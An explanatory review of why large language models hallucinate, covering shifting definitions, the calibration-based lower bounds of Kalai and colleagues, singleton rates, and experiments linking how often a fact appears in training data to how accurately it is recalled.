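# Structural causes of hallucination in large language models: shortcut learning, teacher forcing and unbalanced training data

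## What is a hallucination, and where can a correct fact be lost?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. A hallucination is a plausible statement by an LLM that is false, or that the source in its prompt does not support. The prompt is everything the model receives as input: the question, any instructions and any documents.

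Some hallucinations are easy to explain because the correct fact was not in the training text. A model trained on text collected last year, for example, cannot have learned yesterday's football score. Hallucinations are harder to explain when the fact was in the training text, or even in the prompt, and the model still produced something else. Researchers have proposed several causes that lie in training, including shortcut learning (reliance on surface patterns that usually predict the right answer), teacher forcing (basing every prediction during training on the real preceding text, never on the model's own output) and large differences in how often facts appear in text.

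### False about the world, or at odds with the prompt

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation research, where around 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage in a summary that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the word usually meant a fluent statement that is false about the world. An answer can therefore count as a hallucination under one meaning but not another. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. A model that replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address contradicts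 its source but is right about the world.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations by whether they conflict with the input, the model's own earlier text or the facts. In an example of the first type, a user wants a summary of a text about "my friend Hill" and the model writes about Lucas. In an example of the second, the model names Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA and a few lines later refers to Stern, his predecessor. In an example of the third, a model asked who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was answers Urraca of Castile, though his mother was Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

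Many papers instead divide hallucinations into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, but they don't always define these terms the same way. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), an extrinsic hallucination adds something that nobody can check against the source and that may well be true. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), it is text that conflicts with the training data or with reality. It is clearer to distinguish claims that are false about the world from claims that contradict or go beyond the prompt.

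Researchers also disagree over whether a hallucination has to be confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

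Counting all wrong answers together hides whether the model expressed doubt, which can depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and colleagues took questions that two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked them again in about ten variants. For 36% of these questions, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%.

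### How a model learns from text

Suppose that the training text contains one sentence about an invented composer: "Ada Lindqvist was born in Falun." Software first cuts the sentence into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones; "born" would be a single token and "Lindqvist" probably several. The model's task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. By the chain rule of probability, these predictions multiply to the probability of the whole text:

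p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The rule holds for any text whatever. Training adjusts the model's estimate of each factor by lowering the *cross-entropy loss*, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the training text says "Ada Lindqvist was born in Falun". After "born in", the model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.60 and "Falun" 0.02, because so many Swedish composers in the training text come from Stockholm. The loss at this position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A training step changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, so that "Falun" becomes a little more probable; at a probability of 0.50 the loss would be about 0.7. The formula uses only the probability of the token that actually followed,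 so nothing marks "Stockholm" as false. Its probability falls only because all the probabilities must sum to one. If the text had given the wrong town, the same calculation would have made that town more probable.

*Pretraining* repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and produces a *base model*. During pretraining, the model makes each prediction from the actual preceding text, whereas in use it continues from its own output. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on questions with good answers, usually with the same loss computed only on the answer. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a related method, to steer the model toward the responses people prefer. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, point out that training uses wrong or rejected answers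 as negative examples only in this last phase.

To produce text, the system picks a token using the predicted probabilities, appends it and predicts again. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so with the figures above it would give "Stockholm" every time. Plain random sampling would give it six times in ten.

### Six places to lose a birthplace

A user asks an assistant where Ada Lindqvist was born, and the assistant wrongly answers "Stockholm". The error could have several different causes.

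Perhaps no page in the training corpus mentions her birthplace, so the model had no chance to learn it and can only draw on general text about Swedish composers. Or perhaps the corpus mentioned it once, in a parish history, but training left too little trace of it in the weights, which is called an *encoding failure*.

A model can also have a *recall failure*, where its weights hold the fact but the question does not bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail when the user names the club and asks for the band. Similarly, a model might correctly complete an encyclopaedia entry on Lindqvist but have no answer to "Which composer comes from Falun?"

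A more common association can also displace the correct fact. "Swedish composer" appears with "Stockholm" so often that the model can follow this pattern even when it is wrong for a particular composer. Researchers call this *knowledge overshadowing* when the two facts share part of their wording. Strictly, it is a type of recall failure, but it is listed separately in the chain because it has its own explanation, the imbalance between common and rare facts in the training text.

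The remaining losses happen outside the weights. Many assistants can search the web or a document store and place what they find in the prompt. It is a *retrieval failure* if the search returns a page about a different Lindqvist, and a *grounding failure* if it returns the right page, with Falun in the first line, but the model still answers "Stockholm". Liu and colleagues construct an example in which the prompt contains an encyclopaedia text explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast. Zhang and colleagues report a milder case from their own use of Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named Eihei-ji, which appears nowhere in those paragraphs.

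Papers use "retrieval" both for outside search and for getting a fact out of the weights. Kim and colleagues, for instance, use the second sense when they describe knowledge that is stored but "unretrievable". From here on, *retrieval* means only outside search, and *recall* means getting a fact out of the weights.

These histories need different remedies. More training text helps when the corpus lacks a fact, but not when a model ignores the text it was given. An outside search can supply a fact missing from the weights, but is unnecessary if rewording the question would have brought out the answer. Researchers seldom check whether it would. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of these (11% of the 91) had never tried another phrasing, instruction or decoding setting. A single correct answer to a reworded question,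 with no hint added, is good evidence that the model can reach the fact, but repeated wrong answers leave open whether the fact is absent or merely out of reach.

### Where the lists of causes come from

The list "shortcut learning, teacher forcing, too few negative examples" comes from survey articles. Alansari and Luqman (October 2025) divide a model's development into six stages, from data collection to everyday use, and place these three causes under pretraining. Other surveys give different lists. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) name ten causes and assign three of them to training: overfitting, poor fine-tuning and architectural bias. They used 30 of the 157 papers they initially found, and excluded 58 because the full text was unavailable. Cossio uses seventeen headings, including knowledge overshadowing.

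Two of the surveys disagree about decoding. Alansari and Luqman write that greedy decoding minimises the risk of hallucination and that random sampling raises it. Lamba and colleagues list greedy decoding as a cause, along with low-temperature sampling, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Both claims seem reasonable, because greedy decoding avoids unlucky random draws but repeats an error every time the model ranks it as most likely, as with "Stockholm" above. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement, and surveys mostly collect causes without measuring them.

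For shortcut learning, Alansari and Luqman's October 2025 list cites two papers. Bihani and Rayz (2024), *Learning Shortcuts*, is a short survey of how researchers evaluate language understanding. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, reports experiments on three benchmarks, in which models strongly preferred features from the frequent end of the vocabulary and picked up shortcuts very early in training. Those benchmarks test language understanding, not whether models produce falsehoods when writing freely, and Alansari and Luqman themselves note that hallucination is less frequent in tasks where the model chooses among fixed options. The citations therefore establish that shortcuts exist, but not that they cause hallucination. For exposure bias, the mismatch that teacher forcing creates between training and use,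 Alansari and Luqman rely on a 2020 paper by Wang and Sennrich, which studies hallucination in machine translation.

The claim about negative examples rests on Hamdan and Yuret, whose evidence is even less direct. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, but did not change pretraining or test the model on text it generated itself.

### What counts as evidence for a cause

To show that something causes hallucination, an experimenter has to vary it, hold everything else fixed and see whether the error rate changes. To test the effect of a fact's frequency, they could train two copies of a model on corpora that are identical except that one mentions Lindqvist's birthplace once and the other fifty times. Comparing famous and obscure people in an existing model gives weaker evidence, because obscure people also have more unusual names and less documentation, and either might cause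 the errors.

Hamdan and Yuret come close to this standard for the question they did ask. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Mistral-7B on school science questions with correct answers, and a second copy on the same questions with wrong answers. To choose an answer to a test question, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second. This let them vary the number of wrong answers without changing the number of correct ones. Increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the correct answers added less than one point on average. With the full training set, accuracy was 66% from correct answers alone and 81% with both copies.

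The last comparison is harder to interpret because the scoring rule changed along with the data. A further run, in which the second copy learned from completely unrelated text instead of plausible wrong answers, gives some idea of how much this matters. Accuracy still reached 70%, so about four of the fifteen points do not depend on the wrong answers being relevant. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that the model learned new facts from a few hundred wrong answers. They think the knowledge was already there, hidden by the probability that pretraining had given to other plausible answers.

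Experiments on hallucination need as much care in choosing what to measure as in choosing what to vary. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not measure how often a model makes false statements in open text, and a model can lower that rate by declining to answer more often. A useful experiment therefore counts correct answers, wrong answers and *abstentions* (such as "I don't know") separately. If a change in training produces hallucinations in a small model, the mechanism is real, but its share of a large assistant's errors still has to be measured.

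## Would a model trained only on true text still hallucinate?

A base model trained only on true text would still hallucinate, although it would not learn the many false statements found on web pages. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains only true statements.

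"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. But the training text doesn't show which unseen ones are true, and nearly every possible combination of person, food and restaurant is false. If the model writes text by sampling from its predictions, it will produce such sentences about as often as people do, and most of them will be false.

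Kalai and Vempala call these facts *arbitrary* because no rule connects them to anything else in the text. Inequalities between whole numbers, by contrast, follow a rule that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts of that type.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) extended the proof to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". The revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

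### Telling true statements from false ones

The newer proof compares writing a true statement with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues call this task *Is-It-Valid*. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are true. The other half are plausible falsehoods, each equally likely.

Any language model can do this task, because it gives a probability to every statement. Let p̂(x) be the model's probability for statement x, and p(x) the real probability of x in the text from which the corpus comes. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. Nobody has to run this classifier. It serves only to link two error rates:

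err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, equals |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of all statements above the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives those statements and their real share of text.

The factor of two comes from the classifier's two possible mistakes. One is accepting a falsehood, which happens only when the model generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates an accepted falsehood more than twice as often as it appears there.

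The classifier can also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of real text. They are then 15% of the test, because only half of the test consists of true statements. A calibrated model also places about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|, which is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber truths. The rest of the 30% must fall on falsehoods, so the model's error rate is about twice the classifier's 15%.

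The bound can be tight. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. With one valid answer, 364 false ones and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

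### Why training keeps δ small

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because δ compares the model with real text at only one threshold.

Kalai and colleagues show why cross-entropy training tends to produce it. Take every statement above the threshold, multiply its probability by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to one. The average loss changes by

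−p(A)·ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. If the model gives statements above the threshold 40% of its probability but they make up 55% of real text, a small increase in s lowers the loss. As long as δ is not zero, an adjustment of this type would lower the loss, so training that has reached a minimum should leave δ small. The network must be flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a mild condition for a large model.

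A small δ does not make a model good. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero, but its probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones. A model that only repeats sentences from its error-free training text makes no errors, but it gives zero probability to true sentences outside that text. Its δ is roughly the share of real text that those sentences make up. Pretraining is meant to produce a model that predicts new text, and this one would do that very badly.

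Both the 2023 and the 2025 paper reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 as evidence that real base models are calibrated. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that choosing among four options differs from generating statements. The measurements therefore support the assumption only indirectly.

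### From one-off facts to a minimum error rate

Calculating the bound requires an estimate of how often the model will face a fact that was not in its training text. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If one example is removed at random, its fact is missing from the remaining examples precisely when it appeared only once. The share of such examples therefore approximates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

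For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues call this share the *singleton rate*, or sr, and leave out any training examples that answer "I don't know". When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the classifier cannot tell the true date from a false one, so it errs half the time on average. Twice its overall error rate is therefore about the probability of meeting an unseen birthday, which the singleton rate estimates.

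With N training examples, the resulting theorem for birthdays is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For each person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses: the right date and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance in which facts enter the corpus, and is chosen so that the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

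Suppose that the singleton rate is 0.20. The bound then depends heavily on the number of examples:

| Birthday examples, N | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (the bound is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ |

The common summary of the result, "if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model gets at least 20% wrong", roughly describes the limit for a very large sample and a perfectly calibrated model. With a million examples, the proof guarantees a minimum error rate below 10%. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be much higher, by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N. For sr = 20% and 100 million examples, that is about 20.1%.

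The summary also leaves unclear what the 20% refers to. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear only once divided by the number of training examples, not the number of people. Imagine a million birthday sentences, of which 200,000 concern people mentioned once and 800,000 repeat the birthdays of 50,000 celebrities. The singleton rate is 20%, but 80% of the people are mentioned only once. Similarly, the error rate applies when people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text, so a test with one question per person could give a very different result.

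### Which errors the bound explains

The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, and errs only on birthdays it has never seen. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model gets one-off facts wrong. The proof uses the number of one-off facts to estimate how many other facts are missing from the text.

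If a parish history in the corpus gives Ada Lindqvist's birthplace once, the theorem doesn't explain why the model would get it wrong. The theorem applies to composers whose birthplaces appear nowhere in the corpus. When a model errs on a fact that was in its training text, the cause must be something else, such as a failure to store or recall the fact.

The more general Is-It-Valid bound covers some of these other causes, because a classifier can also do badly when its model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. A trigram model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", but the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common,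 the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues expect references to have a low singleton rate, meaning that few appear only once in the training data, because researchers list their papers on websites and CVs and other people cite them. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references. This does not contradict the bound, which only sets a minimum error rate, but one-off facts cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times and have a singleton rate of about zero.

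Most real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem requires. The theorem treats every possible answer as equally likely until the model sees the right one, but a Swedish name makes a Swedish birthplace more likely, and guessing the largest city will sometimes be correct. A model can use such patterns to make fewer errors than the birthday calculation implies. Kalai and Vempala make the same point with the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. They also concede that hallucination might be less likely with real documents, which contain several related facts, than in their simplified setting.

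The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, as when a prompt asks for a date in the form DD-MM. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when several wordings are possible, but they do not prove it. The 2023 proof avoids this assumption by calculating probabilities for facts instead of sentences. This makes calibration impractical to measure for many models, because a fact can have an enormous number of wordings.

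Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. A person who writes "I don't know Zdan's birthday" describes a gap in their own knowledge, and the model's gaps may be different. For a given question, a calibrated base model says "I don't know" about as often as that response appears in its training text, and this frequency need not depend on whether the model knows the answer.

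### Does it matter that the model predicts one word at a time?

Kalai and colleagues reject next-word prediction as the basic explanation for these errors. They state that their analysis relies on neither next-word prediction nor the Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Next-word prediction can seem to be the cause because a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something, and the likely continuations are dates.

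By the chain rule, the probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so training a model to predict tokens has the same objective as training it to predict whole documents. A model that produced a full page in a single step would therefore have the same lower bound on its hallucination rate, if it were calibrated and trained on the same text.

The *Nature* version is consistent with this. Its abstract attributes the statistical pressure to "next-word pretraining", but Kalai and colleagues define next-word prediction in that version only by the chain rule, which applies to any model. The birthday bound is the same in both versions. Apart from the framing, the main changes are the discussion of capitals and references, and new experiments on how to grade a model's answers.

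The proof does not rule out teacher forcing as a further cause. It does not account for limits on computation, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a particular architecture can introduce additional errors. But it does show that some errors would remain after fixing the training procedure, as long as the model was still a calibrated predictor of text.

### Testing the prediction on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They first used film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 records for each training set, with repeats, and varied how unevenly the repeats were distributed among the records. They trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, and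 counted how many of the generated records were false.

As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, but a calibrated model with 100% one-off facts should be wrong almost every time, so the size of the increase fits only if the models were also badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration grew with the share of one-off facts. They do not treat the bound as an exact formula, because the strength of both effects varied considerably between models and datasets.

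The cause is uncertain for two reasons. With the total fixed at 10,000, fewer repeats also mean more distinct records to learn. In addition, a bigram model has no access to the actor when it generates the director, so it can combine two true records into a false one. Some of its errors therefore come from the model's limitations rather than from missing facts. Miao and Kearns observed that models that used more context hallucinated less.

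The researchers also tested whether deliberately making a model less calibrated would reduce its errors. They fine-tuned four small Transformers on invented biographies. In one run with the smallest, T5-Small, 28% of the facts appeared only once in the training data. Near the end of training, they gave 5% of the examples ten times their normal weight. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions barely changed. Without the extra weight, accuracy would have kept improving slowly and hallucinations would have stayed more frequent.

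The 40% figure does not apply to the kind of model that most assistants use. Both T5 models have a separate component for reading the input, which the two GPT-2 models and current assistants lack. The GPT-2 models hallucinated more after the late change in weights, but improved by 8 to 10% when the extra weight came at the start. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might begin to mention the favoured facts where they do not belong.

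The *Nature* paper describes this study as largely corroborating the theory, which seems fair for the direction of the effect in small models. However, the study is not a fully independent check, because it lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", and these initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. Miao and Kearns also did not pretrain a model from scratch on ordinary text, so their study doesn't show how much of a large model's error rate the bound explains.

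### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion that hallucination is unavoidable, despite the title of their 2023 paper, because developers can reduce it after pretraining if they accept a less calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues go further and describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ would be large because it would no longer reproduce the distribution of ordinary text.

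Giving up calibration does not by itself stop a model from hallucinating. Suppose a model says "12 March" with complete certainty whenever it does not know a birthday. It is very badly calibrated and still wrong about 364 times out of 365. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data is true, every hallucination must be a statement outside it. They show that, with high probability, a model that makes new statements will also make some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.

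One version of the bound in the 2023 proof became useless once the corpus grew large enough, which left open the possibility that more data could eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala avoided this problem by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts. Das and Srivastava obtain a bound that does not need this assumption and does not weaken as the corpus grows.

The result still depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava note that the framework defines truth only by whether a statement can occur in the source. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from it counts as a hallucination, even a correct sum that a model could work out by learning arithmetic. The outlook can be better when the text follows a pattern. Das and Srivastava cite a proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a system can eventually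 generate new, valid sentences of an unknown language after seeing only valid examples.

Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable because some questions are too hard for any algorithm. Kalai and colleagues agree that such questions exist and give the example of decrypting a message without the key. But "I don't know" is a valid answer to these questions too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

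The two sides are partly answering different questions. A system that must answer every question with a specific claim will sometimes be wrong, because it lacks some facts. If it may decline, it can avoid those errors, but it gives fewer answers and has to identify which facts it lacks to avoid refusing questions it could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to train for this, because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

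## Why are models worse on facts that appear rarely in training?

The lower bound in the previous section concerns facts missing from the training text, but models also get many facts wrong that do appear there, especially those that appear only a few times. A few subjects, such as Dante, appear in many thousands of documents, while a very large number appear in only a handful. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts the *long tail*.

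### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this pattern by comparing models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant training documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by using software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. The questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

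Accuracy rose steeply with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Counting documents that mentioned the subject alone, or the answer alone, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both, neither of these simpler counts correlated with accuracy. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on text that connects the subject and answer rather than text about either one.

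Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about obscure subjects are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. When the prompt contained the right paragraph, the GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern as people.

To test whether this correlation is causal, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus, and then trained it again with some documents removed. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts and removed every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly, so the removal made little difference.

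This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the experiment compared the original number of documents only with zero, not with a half or a tenth of that number. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of ten documents may therefore mean that only three or so state the fact.

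### Popularity as a substitute for frequency

Counting documents takes a lot of computation, and outsiders cannot do it when a developer keeps the training data private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the monthly page views of Wikipedia articles instead. The researchers built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relationship, such as who directed a film. They wrote a template for each type and filled it with entries from the Wikidata database, so questions about famous and obscure films have the same wording.

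They tested ten models, and accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every relationship. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B and about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. Most of the larger models' advantage came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

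Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for the colour of something. Accuracy tended to be higher on relationships that can be guessed this way, and popularity mattered less.

PopQA gives only correlational evidence, since Mallen and colleagues did not change any model's training data. Page views also measure how many people read about a subject, not how often the training text states a particular fact about it. Both the PopQA and document-count results measure accuracy, so they do not separate confident false answers from other failures.

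The two studies date from 2022, and their models are now old. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people on rare questions. They reached that figure by extending a trend far beyond any model they tested and assuming that only size changes.

### How many times must a model see a fact?

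Experiments with invented people give more control. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies for up to 20 million of them, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Almost all of these details are random, so a model can predict them reliably only if it has stored them. Each statement of a fact in the training text counts as one *exposure*, whatever the wording.

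Random details also let researchers measure knowledge in bits. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a whole biography, excluding the name, takes about 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's loss to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. A model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly four million of these biographies after 1,000 exposures and roughly two million after 100.

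Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter, could store more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Lack of space therefore seems an unlikely reason for a large model to fail to give Ada Lindqvist's birthplace.

But those models trained only on the biographies the researchers wanted them to learn. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that each person came up less than once on average. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models' capacity for them was 20 times lower than without the extra text. After 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the extra text.

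The extra text, which Allen-Zhu and Li call "junk", contains nothing false, but its facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead filled the same seven-eighths with many repetitions of facts about just 1,000 people, the model's capacity for useful facts did not fall. Marking each useful biography with a special token, as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to twofold.

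In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and real web pages. They found that the biographies' share of the text had to pass a threshold before a model learned many of their facts. In one experiment, biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the training text for a model with 70 million parameters. Even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, the model could complete almost none of the facts. In shorter runs, accuracy began to rise steadily only once the biographies made up more than 30% of the text.

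Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for limited capacity. Suppose that a fact accounts for a share f of all the predictions a model makes in training. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average loss by f bits. The model could instead use the same capacity to predict web pages better. The loss on web pages falls with capacity M roughly as

L(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. One extra unit of capacity lowers this loss by αA·M^(−α−1), which shrinks as M grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. Storing the fact reduces the overall loss more only if f is above a threshold:

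f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

In their experiments, the threshold fell with an exponent of 1.152, close to the theoretical prediction of 1.283. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

On this account, a fact's share of the training text matters as well as the number of exposures. This account may also explain why extra exposures nearly made up for the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment but hardly helped the 70-million-parameter model. A model can learn almost nothing from random biographies that appear less than once on average, whereas a small model trained on web pages has many better uses for its capacity.

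Gu and colleagues also directly changed how often each person appeared in the training text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies of 1.28 million people. They then discarded three-quarters of the people and filled the same share of the text with the rest, so that each remaining person appeared four times as often. Accuracy across the original 1.28 million people rose to 23.5%, so the model had learned nearly all of the remaining quarter. Accuracy was 39.8% when they kept 56% of the people, but fell back almost to zero when they kept 62.5%.

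The evidence from ordinary models is weaker but consistent with this. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reached 60% accuracy on PopQA at lower levels of popularity, though the rate at which this threshold fell with model size differed between families. Page views again served as a proxy for frequency in the training data.

### Hallucinations begin when knowledge does

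Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models, usually with 44 million parameters, as they learned invented biographies. The models first learned how common each answer was, such as what share of people came from each city. Their knowledge of individuals then stayed near zero for a long plateau before they started to learn who came from where. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people.

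Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to *attention*, the mechanism through which a network uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. To predict Lindqvist's birthplace, the network has to use her name, but early in training it mostly used the surrounding words. An error on "Falun" therefore did little to change how the network processed "Lindqvist". To test this explanation, the researchers trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and it learned without a plateau.

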